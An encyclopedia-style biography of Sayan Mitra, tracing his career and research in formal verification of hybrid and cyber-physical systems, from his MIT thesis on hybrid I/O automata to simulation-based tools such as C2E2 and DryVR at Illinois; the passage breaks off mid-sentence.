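# Sayan Mitra: from an MIT doctorate on hybrid systems to verifying autonomous vehicles at Illinois

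## Mitra's career in outline and the problem of verifying hybrid systems

Sayan Mitra is an engineer and computer scientist, and a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every behaviour the model allows. He applies it to cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as cars, aircraft, drones and pacemakers. Mitra wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT under the computer scientist Nancy Lynch and has taught at Illinois since 2008. MIT Press published his textbook, *Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, in 2021.

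Since 2026 Mitra has also directed the university's Center for Autonomy, succeeding Geir Dullerud. The center does research and teaching on self-driving vehicles and robots. In *From the Director*, he writes that 47 students have graduated from its master's programme and describes a 100-by-60-foot motion-capture hall where students fly and drive their robots.

### Degrees, posts and honours

Mitra's faculty page, ECE Illinois' *Sayan Mitra*, lists the three degrees, the full professorship and most of the honours. He joined the faculty in 2008, according to the University of Illinois' *Mitra Wins AFOSR Young Investigator Award* (2012). The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Promotions in Academic Rank and Change in Tenure, 2014-15* (2014) records his promotion to associate professor with tenure. A biography on the website of ICSE 2021, a software engineering conference, adds the Caltech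 fellowship and the visiting posts but gives no dates for them. The fellowship most likely filled the months between the end of August 2007, when Mitra submitted his thesis, and his move to Illinois.

| Year | Degree, post or honour |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Bachelor of Engineering, Jadavpur University, Kolkata (electrical engineering) |
| 2001 | MSc, Indian Institute of Science, Bangalore |
| 2007 | PhD, MIT, with Nancy Lynch as advisor |
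| Probably 2007–08 | Postdoctoral fellow, Center for the Mathematics of Information, Caltech |
| 2008 | Joined the Illinois faculty; assistant professor until 2014 |
| 2011 | CAREER award of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds junior faculty who combine research with teaching |
| 2012 | Young Investigator award of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), for basic research by people within five years of their doctorate |
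| 2013 | C. Holmes MacDonald Outstanding Teaching Award of IEEE-Eta Kappa Nu, the electrical engineers' honour society |
| 2014 | Associate professor with tenure |
| 2018 | Professor of electrical and computer engineering; affiliate professor of computer science |
| 2018 | Dean's Award for Research Excellence, Illinois College of Engineering |
| 2024 | Keynote lecture at HSCC, the conference on Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control |
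| 2026 | Director, Center for Autonomy |
| 2026 | Best paper award, Foundations track, at the joint HSCC and ICCPS conference, with Ege Yuceel and Daniel Liberzon |
| Undated | Visiting faculty posts at Oxford University and at the Air Force Research Laboratory, Kirtland |
| Undated | John Bardeen Faculty Scholar, a named title for Illinois faculty |

The Bardeen title probably dates from 2024 or earlier, because *Sayan Mitra*, a short biography on the security research site SoS-VO, lists it alongside the post of associate head for graduate affairs, which Mitra's homepage dates to 2023–24. Damery (2013) explains in *Mitra receives outstanding teaching award* that the teaching award is national and goes to one electrical engineering professor each year. When he received it, Mitra was teaching the introductory computer engineering course and helping to redesign the department's curriculum.

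The two early research grants paid for closely related work. The CAREER project concerned machines whose parts are in different places, where messages can get lost and one part can fail without the others noticing. Researchers from the tractor maker John Deere took part because the company wanted to design control systems for future tractors with less effort, according to the University of Illinois' *Mitra receives CAREER award for work on reliability of distributed cyber-physical systems* (2011). The Air Force project, "Verification Engines for Hybrid Networks", concerned software that coordinates the flight paths of groups of aircraft and must keep them a safe distance apart. Both projects faced the same difficulty, which Mitra has spent most of his career working on.

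### Two kinds of change in one machine

A hybrid system is one whose state changes both in jumps and continuously. The jumps are software decisions, such as a controller switching a motor off or a program moving from "cruise" to "brake". The continuous changes are physical motion, which differential equations describe. The state is the value of every variable in the model at one moment. For a car, those variables might be position, speed and heading, along with the program's own variables. A run of the system, or execution, alternates between stretches of motion and software decisions.

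Each kind of change has its own mathematics, and the two are hard to combine. Physical processes are continuous, so a car that starts a centimetre further left follows nearly the same path. In a program, however, a very small change in the input can produce a completely different result, as Kantor (2010) notes in *Mitra works to improve reliability in embedded systems*. The time scales also differ, since computations take nanoseconds while a car's speed changes far more slowly. A model of a program usually allows several possible next steps, because nobody knows in advance which message will arrive first, whereas a differential equation normally fixes one future for each starting point. Computer scientists developed methods for the discrete models and control engineers developed others for the equations, but neither set handles the whole machine.

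A system's reachable set contains every state it can get into from its allowed starting states. An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state, such as "these two aircraft are at least a mile apart". Proving a machine safe in this sense means proving that its safety requirement is an invariant, or equivalently that the reachable set contains no bad state.

Engineers usually test instead, running the machine or a simulation of it from several starting points and watching what happens. Each test follows one execution, but a hybrid system has infinitely many, since its starting position alone can take any value in a range. Gudeman (2014) writes in *Mitra develops verification tool for trustworthy cyber-physical systems* that laboratory tests check a finite number of outcomes and then miss behaviour that appears only after deployment. A failed test proves that a fault exists,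 but even a thousand passed tests don't show what happens between the points the engineers tried.

### A thermostat that looks too seldom

A heater and a thermometer are enough to illustrate the problem of verifying hybrid systems. The heater should keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees. The room warms by 0.5 degrees a minute while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. The controller reads the thermometer only every two minutes. It switches the heater on at a reading of 18 or below, switches it off at 22 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The system's state therefore consists of the temperature *x*, whether the heater is on, and the time *t* in minutes since the last reading.

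A controller that read the thermometer continuously would keep the room in range, but this one reads it only at intervals. Suppose the heater is off and the reading is 18.01. That is above 18, so the heater stays off, and two minutes later the room has cooled another degree to 17.01. Similarly, if the heater is on and the reading is 21.99, it keeps running until the room reaches 22.99. The delay between readings is enough to break the invariant, even though the thermometer is exact, the heater works and the program follows its rule.

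Testing can miss this. Suppose an engineer starts the room at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, with the controller taking its first reading immediately. From 20 degrees with the heater off, the next readings are 19 and then exactly 18, when the heater comes on. The room warms to exactly 22 and the heater goes off. All five tests pass, and would still pass if they ran for a year. But from 20.01 degrees, the room is at 17.01 six minutes later. Every starting temperature that is not a whole number eventually leads to a violation, so the engineer has tested the only five starting temperatures that work.

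A finer grid of tests would catch this fault, because only one quantity varies at the start. Real machines have many more varying quantities. Testing ten values for each of 20 quantities requires 10²⁰ combinations and still leaves the values in between untested.

A proof goes about it differently. It looks for a description of the states that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. For the thermostat, two lines will do:

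- heater off: 18 − 0.5*t* < *x* < 23 − 0.5*t*
- heater on: 17 + 0.5*t* < *x* < 22 + 0.5*t*

Just after the first reading, *t* is zero, and any room between 18 and 22 degrees satisfies the line for its heater setting. Between readings, both ends of each range move at the same rate as the temperature, so a room that starts inside the range stays inside it. The remaining case is the jumps, which happen when *t* reaches 2. If the heater has been off, *x* is then between 17 and 22. If *x* is 18 or lower, the heater comes on, *t* returns to zero, and the second line requires a temperature between 17 and 22, which the room has. If *x* is above 18, the heater stays off and the first line requires a temperature between 18 and 23, which the room also has. The argument for a heater that has been on is symmetric.

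The temperature therefore stays strictly between 17 and 23 degrees, although it can come arbitrarily close to either. Checking a handful of cases is enough to prove this for infinitely many executions of unlimited length. The same reasoning also yields a repair. If the controller switches on at 19 and off at 21, the delay can carry the temperature at most one degree past either threshold, so the room stays between 18 and 22 as the designer wanted.

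The proof covers the model, and a real room may behave differently. If somebody opens a window and the room cools by a degree a minute, a reading of 18.01 can be followed by one of 16.01, and the proof does not rule this out. Mitra writes in his doctoral thesis, *A Verification Framework for Hybrid Systems* (2007), that the guarantee carries over to the real software if the software conforms to the model.

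### Why no algorithm settles the general case

The thermostat proof needed someone to come up with the two lines. It would be far more convenient to hand a program the description of any hybrid system and have it compute the reachable set. For one narrow class this works. Mitra describes that class, the initialized rectangular systems, as a finite number of clocks under three restrictions:

- Each clock runs at a constant rate, though different clocks may run at different rates.
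- When the clocks meet certain conditions they restart from zero, and only then do they take on new rates. This is the "initialized" part.
- The conditions that trigger a restart never compare two clocks. "Clock A has reached 5" is allowed, and "clock A has overtaken clock B" is not.

Under these restrictions, an algorithm can compute the reachable set in PSPACE, meaning that the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the system's description, though its running time may still grow exponentially. Relaxing any one of the three restrictions makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system in the wider class. Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya established this boundary in 1995.

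A common way to prove such results is to show that a system of clocks can work as a computer. A clock reading of 1/2ⁿ stands for a counter that holds the number *n*. With clocks that run at different speeds, the system can halve the reading, which adds one to the counter, or double it, which subtracts one. Two such counters are enough to carry out any computation. An algorithm that could always determine whether the system reaches a given state could also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

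The permitted class is small and excludes even the thermostat, because the room's temperature does not restart from zero when the heater switches on. A more realistic room also breaks the first restriction, since it cools faster when it is colder outside. Cars and aircraft fit the restrictions even less well, because their paths curve and their speeds change. Individual systems can still be verifiable, and the thermostat's proof took half a page. But undecidability means that no single method will work for every system, so anyone who wants proofs about hybrid systems has to accept some limitation.

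One way to keep verification automatic is to use a less realistic model. According to Mitra, researchers who came from the theory of concurrent programs had mostly done this, allowing complicated software but only simple motion. Control theorists modeled more general motion, with isolated switching events. Another way is to choose an application with small programs. The University of Illinois reported that in 2011 Mitra called automatic proofs of correctness "sort of the Holy Grail of computer science", but pointed out that programs for controlling cars, though complex, are usually much smaller than other software, which gives automatic analysis a chance.

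Sridhar Duggirala, a graduate student in the Illinois group, described simulation as scalable and efficient but incomplete in the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Research combines simulations and static analysis to verify cyberphysical systems*. He said verification gives mathematical guarantees but does not scale to large systems. In 2010 Mitra told Kantor that his work stood out for its "rigorous modeling and proofs as opposed to simulations", but in 2014 Gudeman reported that Mitra's tools combined the two, because the continuity of physical motion lets a simulation guide the search for ways the software can break.

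In the thesis he had instead kept the models general, with almost no limits on the software or the motion, and accepted that a person would have to supply part of each proof.

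## Doctoral work at MIT with Nancy Lynch, to 2007

A person usually supplies the invariant, the equivalent of the two lines in the thermostat proof. Checking it case by case is more routine, and if a case fails, the person revises the invariant and tries again. Mitra built the thesis around this division of labour and designed software that could check the routine cases.

He also needed ways to split a large system into components and to replace a complicated component with a simpler one, so that nobody has to reason about the whole system at once. Lynch's earlier work supplied both. In the acknowledgments, Mitra says she strongly influenced which problems he chose and how he presented the solutions.

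### From I/O automata to state models

An I/O automaton models a program as a state machine that communicates with other machines through named actions. Some actions are inputs, which the machine cannot block. The rest are outputs, or internal actions hidden from other machines. The original version does not represent how much time passes. In 1991 Merritt, Modugno and Tuttle added time limits, so that a model could require an action to happen, say, between two and five seconds after it becomes possible. Later timed I/O automata let variables change continuously between actions, but components could still communicate only through actions. *Hybrid I/O Automata*, by Lynch, Roberto Segala and Frits Vaandrager (2003), described a model in which one component can also read another's continuously changing variables, as a sensor reads an aircraft's height.

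A car with a separate brake controller illustrates the main definitions. The car's speed and acceleration are internal variables, its position is an output, and "brake on" and "brake off" are input actions. An execution of the car is written τ₀ *a*₁ τ₁ *a*₂ τ₂ …, where each *a* is an action and each τ is a trajectory, a function that gives the value of every variable over a stretch of time. Removing the internal variables and internal actions leaves the trace. For the car, this is its position over time and the moments when the brakes went on or off.

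Automaton A implements automaton B if they have the same inputs and outputs and every trace of A is also a trace of B. For example, a model of a car that always brakes at 5 metres per second squared implements a less specific model that allows anything between 4 and 6. Composition joins automata by matching the names they share, so that the controller's output "brake on" becomes the car's input. If A implements B, then A composed with any component C implements B composed with C. An engineer can therefore prove that the less specific car model never hits a wall, and the result still holds when the detailed model replaces it.

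When two components each take the other's output as input, their constraints on these variables may conflict. No trajectory then satisfies both, so time cannot advance in the model and the composition is not a proper hybrid I/O automaton.

The 2003 model represents the motion of an automaton as a set of functions of time, with no rule for how to write them down. This makes the model very general but hard to use with the methods of control engineers, which work on equations. In his structured hybrid I/O automata, Mitra specified the motion with a collection of "state models". Each state model contains differential and algebraic equations or inequalities, a condition that determines where they apply, and a stopping condition at which the motion must end and a software step must follow. The car has one state model for braking, in which the acceleration lies between two negative limits, and another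 for coasting, in which it is zero.

Mitra proved that automata in this form are still hybrid I/O automata, so Lynch's theorems still apply. The form also lets people check an invariant one state model at a time. The automata can model software with counters, trees and queues, whereas most automatic tools of the period used models whose discrete state was one of a finite list of modes.

### The model helicopter

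The main safety proof in the thesis concerns a laboratory helicopter made by Quanser, with two rotors at the ends of a frame that hangs from a long pivoting arm. A user flies it with a joystick or control software. If it pitches too high, the arm strains a joint, and if it pitches too low, the frame hits the ground. The proof, which requires a queue, first appeared in a conference paper, *Safety verification of model helicopter controller using hybrid input/output automata* (2003).

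The model is a composition of five automata:

- The helicopter has a pitch angle θ and a pitch velocity *v*, which obey θ′ = *v* and *v*′ = *u* − Ω² cos θ. The rotors supply *u*, and the cosine term represents gravity.
- A sensor reports the angle and velocity once every *d*ₛ seconds. The reported angle is always within ε₀ of the true one, and the reported velocity within ε₁.
- A user controller can send any command between *u*ₘᵢₙ and *u*ₘₐₓ.
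- A supervisor receives the readings and the user's commands. It either passes a command on or substitutes its own.
- An actuator keeps each command in a queue for *d*ₐ seconds before applying it to the rotors.

The model covers only pitch. On the testbed, the experimenters suppress roll and yaw by starting both at zero and giving the two rotors identical commands. Because the modeled user controller can issue any command within the rotors' limits, every actual controller implements it, and one proof covers them all.

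The model assumes that the sensor's error stays within ε₀ and ε₁, and the proof does not establish this for a real sensor. The assumption is modest for a joint that measures its own angle, as long as the instrument works.

The supervisor should interfere as little as possible while keeping the angle within its limits. To find when it must step in, Mitra worked backwards from the limits through five nested regions, I ⊂ U ⊂ R ⊂ C ⊂ S, each a set of angles and velocities.

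S contains every state whose angle is within the limits. A helicopter whose angle is just below the upper limit and rising fast is in S, but no command can stop it in time. C contains the states from which an immediate full correction can still keep the angle within the limits. Braking distance determines the edge of C. If the rotors can always decelerate an upward motion at a rate of at least *b*, a helicopter whose angle is a distance *D* below the limit and rising at speed *v* can stop in time as long as *v*² ≤ 2*bD*.

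A correction takes effect only after *d*ₐ seconds, however, because the queue still holds the commands from the previous *d*ₐ seconds. R contains the states from which the helicopter stays within C for that long, whatever those commands are. The supervisor also receives readings of the helicopter's state only at intervals and with some error. A reading is in U if the helicopter would remain in R until the next reading from any true state that could have produced it. The user keeps control only while the readings fall in U. After taking over, the supervisor returns control only when a reading falls in the smaller region I, which prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth at the edge of U.

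The highest safe upward velocity after an unavoidable delay *t* is

*v* = −*mt* + √(2*b*(*D* + ½*mt*²)),

where *m* is the difference between *u*ₘₐₓ and *u*ₘᵢₙ. For C the delay is zero, for R it is *d*ₐ, and for U it is *d*ₐ + *d*ₛ. For U the distance *D* also shrinks by ε₀ and the resulting velocity by ε₁, and I doubles both of these margins.

As a made-up example, suppose the helicopter is 1 radian below its upper limit, *b* is 2 and *m* is 4 radians per second squared, *d*ₐ and *d*ₛ are both 0.1 seconds, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.05 radians in angle and 0.05 radians per second in velocity. For U and I, the distance and velocity are the sensor's readings.

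| Region | What the region allows for | Highest upward velocity (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|
| S | Angle limits only | No limit |
| C | Braking distance | 2.00 |
| R | Braking distance and actuator delay | 1.62 |
| U | The same, plus the sampling interval and sensor error | 1.18 |
| I | The same, with double the error margin | 1.08 |

Delay and error have reduced the velocity at which the user can keep control by about 40 per cent. If the actuator were slow enough or the sensor inaccurate enough, U would vanish and the user could never fly the helicopter.

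S is too large to prove invariant directly, because a fast-rising helicopter leaves it. Mitra instead proved that C is an invariant, using 12 intermediate invariants and 5 lemmas. Many of these are bookkeeping, such as the facts that the next reading is never more than *d*ₛ away and that commands leave the queue in order. Only three of the invariants required serious work with the helicopter's equations.

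While the user has control, the worst case is a reading at the edge of U followed by full power until the next reading. Mitra defined a family of regions that widen as the next reading approaches, the widest being R, and showed that the helicopter is always inside the current region.

When the supervisor takes over, its commands go to the back of the queue, so the rotors keep following the user's commands for *d*ₐ seconds. The helicopter's state may get worse during this time, but a similar family of regions, growing from R to C, contains it throughout.

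From then on, the rotors push in the right direction. For this phase, Mitra showed that the direction of motion never points outward anywhere on the edge of C, which let him avoid solving the differential equation. At the corner where the angle is at its upper limit and the velocity is zero, the motion runs along the edge, so he needed a separate calculation to show that it then turns inward.

Every reachable state belongs to one of these situations, so the helicopter always stays in C and therefore in S. The proof holds for any limits and delays that satisfy certain relations. For instance, the rotors must be strong enough to overcome gravity, and the helicopter must not be able to cross I between two readings.

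### Stability and average dwell time

Safety proofs of this kind do not show that a system is stable, which means, roughly, that it approaches a target state and stays near it, wherever it starts. A system with several modes can be unstable even if each mode is stable by itself, because each switch may add a disturbance, and rapid switching lets the disturbances accumulate. Mitra credits Daniel Liberzon, a control theorist already at Illinois, with making it possible to bring control theory into this part of the work.

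The relevant measure is the average dwell time. A system has average dwell time τ if there is a constant *N*₀ such that, in every stretch of every execution, the number of switches *N* and the duration *T* satisfy

*N* ≤ *N*₀ + *T*/τ.

The constant allows occasional bursts of quick switches, but over a long period the system can switch at most about once per τ.

João Hespanha and Stephen Morse proved in 1999 that sufficiently slow switching guarantees stability. Their theorem uses a Lyapunov function for each mode, which measures how far the system is from its target, much as energy measures how far a pendulum is from rest. Within a mode, this measure shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λ*t*). At a switch, another mode's function takes over and the measure may jump, but by no more than a factor μ. After *N* switches in time *T*, it is at most μᴺe^(−2λ*T*) times its starting value. Putting in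 the bound on *N* shows that it tends to zero whenever

τ > ln μ / (2λ).

If μ is 2 and λ is 0.5, τ must exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 time units. If τ is 1 and *N*₀ is 0, at most ten switches can occur in ten time units. They multiply the measure by at most 1,024, while the decay divides it by about 22,000. If τ is 0.5 instead, there could be 20 switches, which could multiply the measure by more than a million. The theorem doesn't guarantee stability in that case, although the system might still be stable.

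Control theory already had methods for finding the functions. The thesis gives two ways to prove the remaining condition, that a given system switches as slowly as the theorem requires.

One way is to restate the question as an invariant. Mitra and Liberzon had already taken this approach in *Stability of Hybrid Automata with Average Dwell Time*. In the thesis, Mitra adds a counter to the model that goes up by one at every switch and down by one every τ time units. If the counter can never exceed some fixed number, switching is slow enough when measured from the start of an execution. To cover every later stretch, the bound must apply to the counter's rise above its lowest earlier value. Otherwise, a long burst of switches could go undetected after the counter had fallen far below zero.

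The smallest example is a gas burner that repeatedly leaks for 4 seconds and then runs for at least 20 seconds without leaking. Each cycle contains two switches and takes at least 24 seconds, so the average dwell time should be 12 seconds. Mitra added the counter and ran HyTech, an existing automatic checker, which confirmed that value. For a switching controller with more complicated equations, he proved the bound on the counter by hand.

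The other way is to search for a counterexample, an execution that switches too often. This is an optimization problem, where the quantity to maximize is the number of switches beyond what τ allows. If every switch resets the continuous variables, the search only needs to cover cycles, which are executions that return to their starting state. Mitra proved that for a system with *m* modes, cycles of at most *m*³ switches suffice. If the variables also change at constant rates, a standard mixed-integer linear programming solver can do the search.

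Mitra tried the search on a thermostat that may switch anywhere within a band of temperatures. The temperature follows exponential curves and does not reset, so he first proved that a simpler model switches at least as quickly. In that model, the heater stays off for at least 40 time units and on for at least 15. The solver found no counterexample for τ = 27 but found one for τ = 28. These results fit a cycle of 55 time units with two switches, and they mean the original thermostat's average dwell time is at least 27.

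When the variables do not reset, the search can refute a proposed τ but not confirm it. Mitra suggests lowering τ until the search finds no counterexample, then trying to prove that value with the counter. ECE Illinois lists a 2008 journal article by Mitra, Liberzon and Lynch on verifying average dwell time.

### Adding probabilities

The helicopter model allows a reading anywhere within the error bounds but doesn't specify which errors are likely. The second half of the thesis introduces probabilities. Mitra writes that the control theorist Sanjoy Mitter shaped his thinking on this subject and encouraged him to take the courses he needed.

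Some choices, such as which of several components acts next, have no natural probability. Mitra used a schedule fixed in advance to make these choices. Continuous quantities and endless executions cause another problem. In an infinite series of coin tosses, each particular sequence has probability zero, yet heads comes up infinitely often with probability one, so adding up the probabilities of single executions does not work. Mitra placed conditions on the automata to ensure that the sets of executions one might ask about have well-defined probabilities.

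Mitra also introduced an approximate definition of implementation. Under the exact definition, a system that loses a message with probability 0.011 does not implement one that loses it with probability 0.010, although the difference may hardly matter. In his version, A implements B to within ε if every probability distribution over traces that A can produce is within a distance ε of one that B can produce. His proof methods for this relation cover systems that change only in discrete steps. For probabilistic systems with continuous motion, the thesis provides the model and leaves most of the verification methods to future work.

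### Checking proofs by machine

The helicopter proof is about ten pages long, and a small change to the model could invalidate any of its steps. Mitra wanted a computer to check such proofs. He chose PVS, a theorem prover from the research institute SRI. The user writes definitions and proof steps in a formal logic, and PVS checks each step.

Mitra designed a translator that turns descriptions of hybrid systems into PVS definitions, and Hongping Lim built a prototype of it for timed I/O automata. Myla Archer had earlier written PVS strategies, which are programs that carry out the routine parts of invariant proofs. She and Mitra worked on further strategies for proving that one automaton implements another. A strategy splits the proof into a case for each action and state model, proves the easy cases and returns the rest to the user with identifying labels. After a small change to the model,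 PVS can rerun the saved proof automatically.

In Mitra's case studies, which included a failure detector and a race between two processes, proofs with the strategies took at least 30 per cent fewer steps than proofs with ordinary PVS commands. Mitra warns that the comparison may not be entirely fair, because he had designed the translation to suit the strategies. The prototype handled only variables that change at constant rates, unless the user solved the equations by hand. The case studies all had simple motion, and the helicopter proof was done only on paper.

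The language for timed I/O automata became the basis of Tempo, a toolset that combines simulation and automatic checking with some of the thesis's proof methods. In 2008, Archer, Lim, Lynch, Mitra and Shinya Umeno published a journal article on proofs with Tempo. Umeno used the PVS interface for a large case study, a safety proof for an aircraft landing protocol. Mitra saw this as encouraging evidence that the approach could handle realistic systems.

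He nevertheless concluded that writing such proofs, even with the strategies, "is not routine and takes significant effort", because the strategies automate only the shallow parts. He expected strategies written for particular fields to make the method practical, but only for systems with relatively simple motion.

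## From Caltech to Illinois: automating proofs about vehicles and devices, 2007 to 2018

Mitra's fellowship at Caltech's Center for the Mathematics of Information led to a collaboration with the control theorist Richard Murray, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn and Andrew Lamperski, which continued after he moved to Illinois. They studied Alice, a full-sized driverless vehicle that had already failed. Caltech had built Alice and entered it in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition organized by the US defence research agency DARPA.

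### Why Alice stuttered

At the qualifying event, Alice completed two of the three tasks. In the third, which required left turns into moving traffic, Alice got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, lurching forward and slowing down in the middle of an intersection, and nearly caused a collision.

In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (final version 2012), Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues trace the failure to three parts of the design that were each reasonable alone. The planner could command a sharp left turn. The steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism, so Alice could not follow the turn closely and drifted off the path. A fast obstacle-avoidance system then braked because the vehicle had strayed too far. Braking kept the speed low, which kept the steering limit in force, and the cycle repeated. Thousands of hours of simulation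 and more than 300 miles of field tests had not revealed the fault.

Many control programs work in the same rhythm as Alice's. They recalculate their commands at roughly regular intervals, and in between the machine moves under the last command. New waypoints or sensor readings may arrive in the meantime, but they affect the motion only at the next recalculation. The paper gives a way to prove invariants for all systems of this kind. It takes each edge of the proposed safe region separately and requires one of two things at every recalculation:

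- The new command ensures that the motion at that edge never points outward.
- The machine is too far from the edge to reach it before the next recalculation.

If the distance is at least *c* and the speed at most *b*, the machine cannot reach the edge within *c*/*b*. For example, a vehicle half a metre from the edge and moving at no more than 10 metres per second is safe for 0.05 seconds. As at the edge of the helicopter's region, nobody has to solve the differential equations. Optimization software can check such conditions automatically for some systems, but the algebra in the proof for Alice is done by hand.

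Alice's controller steers according to two errors, the distance from the planned path and the angle between the vehicle's heading and the path. The proof uses a sequence of shrinking regions that limit both errors. As Alice drives along a straight segment, it passes from each region into the next until the errors reach a minimum. A longer segment leaves smaller errors at its end, so a sharper turn can safely follow it.

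The result bounds how far Alice strays from its path and guarantees that it reaches each waypoint in turn, provided several conditions hold. The planner must follow a formula relating the length of each segment to the sharpness of the next turn, and a new path must start at the vehicle's position and roughly in its direction of travel. The brakes must not come on at very low speeds or stay on too long. If the planner also keeps every path far enough from obstacles, Alice cannot hit them.

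These conditions explain the failure. Sharper turns require a larger safe region, which allows braking only at higher speeds. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that the team had not calculated this trade-off and had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. The proof gives rules for a planner to follow, but it does not show that Alice's planner followed them. It also assumes that the controller knows the vehicle's exact position.

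### Turning a simulation into a proof

A person still had to propose the regions for Alice. At Illinois, Mitra's group looked for a way to compute the reachable set from simulations, which engineers run anyway. Each simulation covers only one starting state, so the group also needed a bound on the system's behavior from nearby starting states.

Duggirala (2015), in *Dynamic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis that Mitra supervised with the Illinois computer scientist Mahesh Viswanathan, develops such a bound, the discrepancy function. Write ξ(*x*, *t*) for the state at time *t* of the run that starts at *x*. A function β is a discrepancy function if, for any two starting states *x* and *x*′,

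‖ξ(*x*, *t*) − ξ(*x*′, *t*)‖ ≤ β(*x*, *x*′, *t*),

and if β shrinks to zero as *x*′ approaches *x*. The inequality bounds how far apart two runs can drift. The shrinking ensures that starting states closer together give a tighter bound.

The verification algorithm then works as follows:

1. Cover the set of allowed starting states with small balls.
2. Simulate one run from the centre of each ball, up to a fixed time.
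3. Widen the run by the discrepancy function. The resulting tube contains every run that starts in the ball.
4. If the tube misses the unsafe set, discard the ball. If the simulated run itself enters the unsafe set, report it as a counterexample. Otherwise, replace the ball with smaller ones and return to step 2.
5. When no balls remain, report that the system is safe.

For example, suppose a system has one variable that obeys *x*′ = −*x*, where the prime now means the rate of change, and starts anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Every run decays as e^(−*t*), and so does the gap between any two runs, so the discrepancy function is the starting gap times e^(−*t*). A simulation from 1.0 reaches 0.368 at time 1. Every starting state lies within 0.1 of 1.0, so the tube at that time is 0.368 ± 0.037. Its upper edge is 0.405 and keeps falling, which proves that every run stays below 0.5 from then on.

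If the limit instead applies from time 0.75, the tube at that time runs from 0.425 to 0.520 and the answer is unclear, so the algorithm splits the starting range in half. The lower half is safe, but the upper half, simulated from 1.05, gives a tube from 0.472 to 0.520. After another split, the simulation from 1.075 reaches 0.508 at time 0.75, which violates the limit.

Simulators make small numerical errors, so the group's tool, C2E2 (Compare-Execute-Check-Engine), uses simulations that return a region guaranteed to contain the true run. For a hybrid system, the tube at the end of one mode supplies the starting states for the next. Because the tube is wider than the true reachable set, it may meet a switching condition that no actual run meets. The algorithm therefore records whether the switch was certain or only possible for each part of the tube.

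Any answer the algorithm gives is correct, provided that the discrepancy function is correct. It always finishes if the system is safe or unsafe by some margin. If the system only just touches its limit, the algorithm could keep splitting the starting set forever. Duggirala notes that no automatic method can promise much more for an undecidable problem.

### Where the discrepancy function comes from

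In the version that Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan published in 2013, the user had to supply β by annotating the model with a discrepancy function for each mode. Control theory offers ways to find such a function for certain kinds of equations, but no general method for nonlinear systems.

A crude function is easy to find but often useless. If a constant *L* limits how sharply the equations respond to a change in the state, the gap between two runs grows at most as e^(*Lt*). For *x*′ = −*x*, *L* is 1, so the bound at time 10 is about 22,000 times the starting gap, even though the runs are converging. With this bound, the algorithm would need more than 4,400 simulations instead of one to prove the limit of 0.5 up to that time.

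In 2015 Mitra and his doctoral student Chuchu Fan published an algorithm that computes the function during the simulation. It first roughly encloses the runs over a short period. It then examines the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each variable's rate of change depends on every variable, within that enclosure. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix's symmetric part bounds the rate at which neighbouring runs separate, and a negative value means that they converge. For *x*′ = −*x*, the eigenvalue is −1 and the algorithm recovers e^(−*t*). If runs spiral, the computed bound can grow even though the runs stay close together. A change of coordinates avoids this but multiplies the starting error by a constant.

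In *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues tested the new algorithm on a model of a car engine's control system. Researchers at Toyota had published a set of such models in 2014 as a challenge to the field. The controller must keep the air-to-fuel ratio near 14.7, or near 12.5 when the driver demands full power, because the ratio affects emissions and fuel consumption. The model has four modes and highly nonlinear equations. Flow*, another tool designed for such equations, could not verify it.

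The group took two sets of driver behaviour from the challenge and checked each requirement over at most 20 time units. C2E2 now needed only the Jacobian from the user.

| Mode | Requirement on the air-fuel ratio | Result | Simulations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Within 20% of target | Proved | 50 | 10 min 21 s |
| Startup | Within 2% of target | Violated | 2 | 24 s |
| Normal | Within 5% of target after 9 time units | Proved | 50 | 10 min 28 s |
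| Normal | Within 2% of target from 1 time unit after the throttle opens | Proved | 50 | 10 min 15 s |
| Power | Within 20% of target | Proved | 53 | 11 min 12 s |
| Power | Within 10% of target | Violated | 4 | 43 s |

As far as Duggirala and colleagues knew, this was the first verification of any model in the set. It covers every starting state in the chosen range, but only the selected driver behaviour. C2E2 could not handle the more detailed engine models, which contain time delays and look-up tables. Roohi, Wang and colleagues, including Viswanathan and Geir Dullerud but not Mitra, simulated the most complicated model and obtained a statistical result for at least 98 per cent of the possible initial conditions (*Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, 2017).

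Another difficulty is that a discrepancy function may be hard to find for a large system with many interacting parts. Mitra worked on this with Dullerud, a control theorist at Illinois, and Zhenqi Huang, another of his doctoral students. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2014) annotate each component separately in *Verification from Simulations and Modular Annotations*.

The group worked with Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford to apply a similar idea to the heart. In *Invariant Verification of Nonlinear Hybrid Automata Networks of Cardiac Cells*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2014) automatically computed a function for each module that also accounts for the signals it receives from other modules. In *Simulation-based Verification of Cardiac Pacemakers with Guaranteed Coverage*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2015) used discrepancy functions to check pacemakers over a limited time and to find safe ranges for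 their settings.

### DryVR and the loss of certainty

All these methods need equations, and manufacturers often have none that a verification tool can use. *Building DryVR* (Qi, 2018), a master's thesis under Mitra, gives the example of CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator. Its models have hundreds of components and thousands of parameters, so an engineer who can run one can hardly write out its Jacobian.

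Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, treat the vehicle's motion as a black box that can only be simulated. They still require an explicit graph of the software's modes, showing which switches can happen and when. The program learns a discrepancy function for each mode from a sample of runs. It assumes that the gap between two runs is at most *K*e^(γ*t*) times the starting gap and looks for suitable values of *K* and γ. Taking logarithms gives

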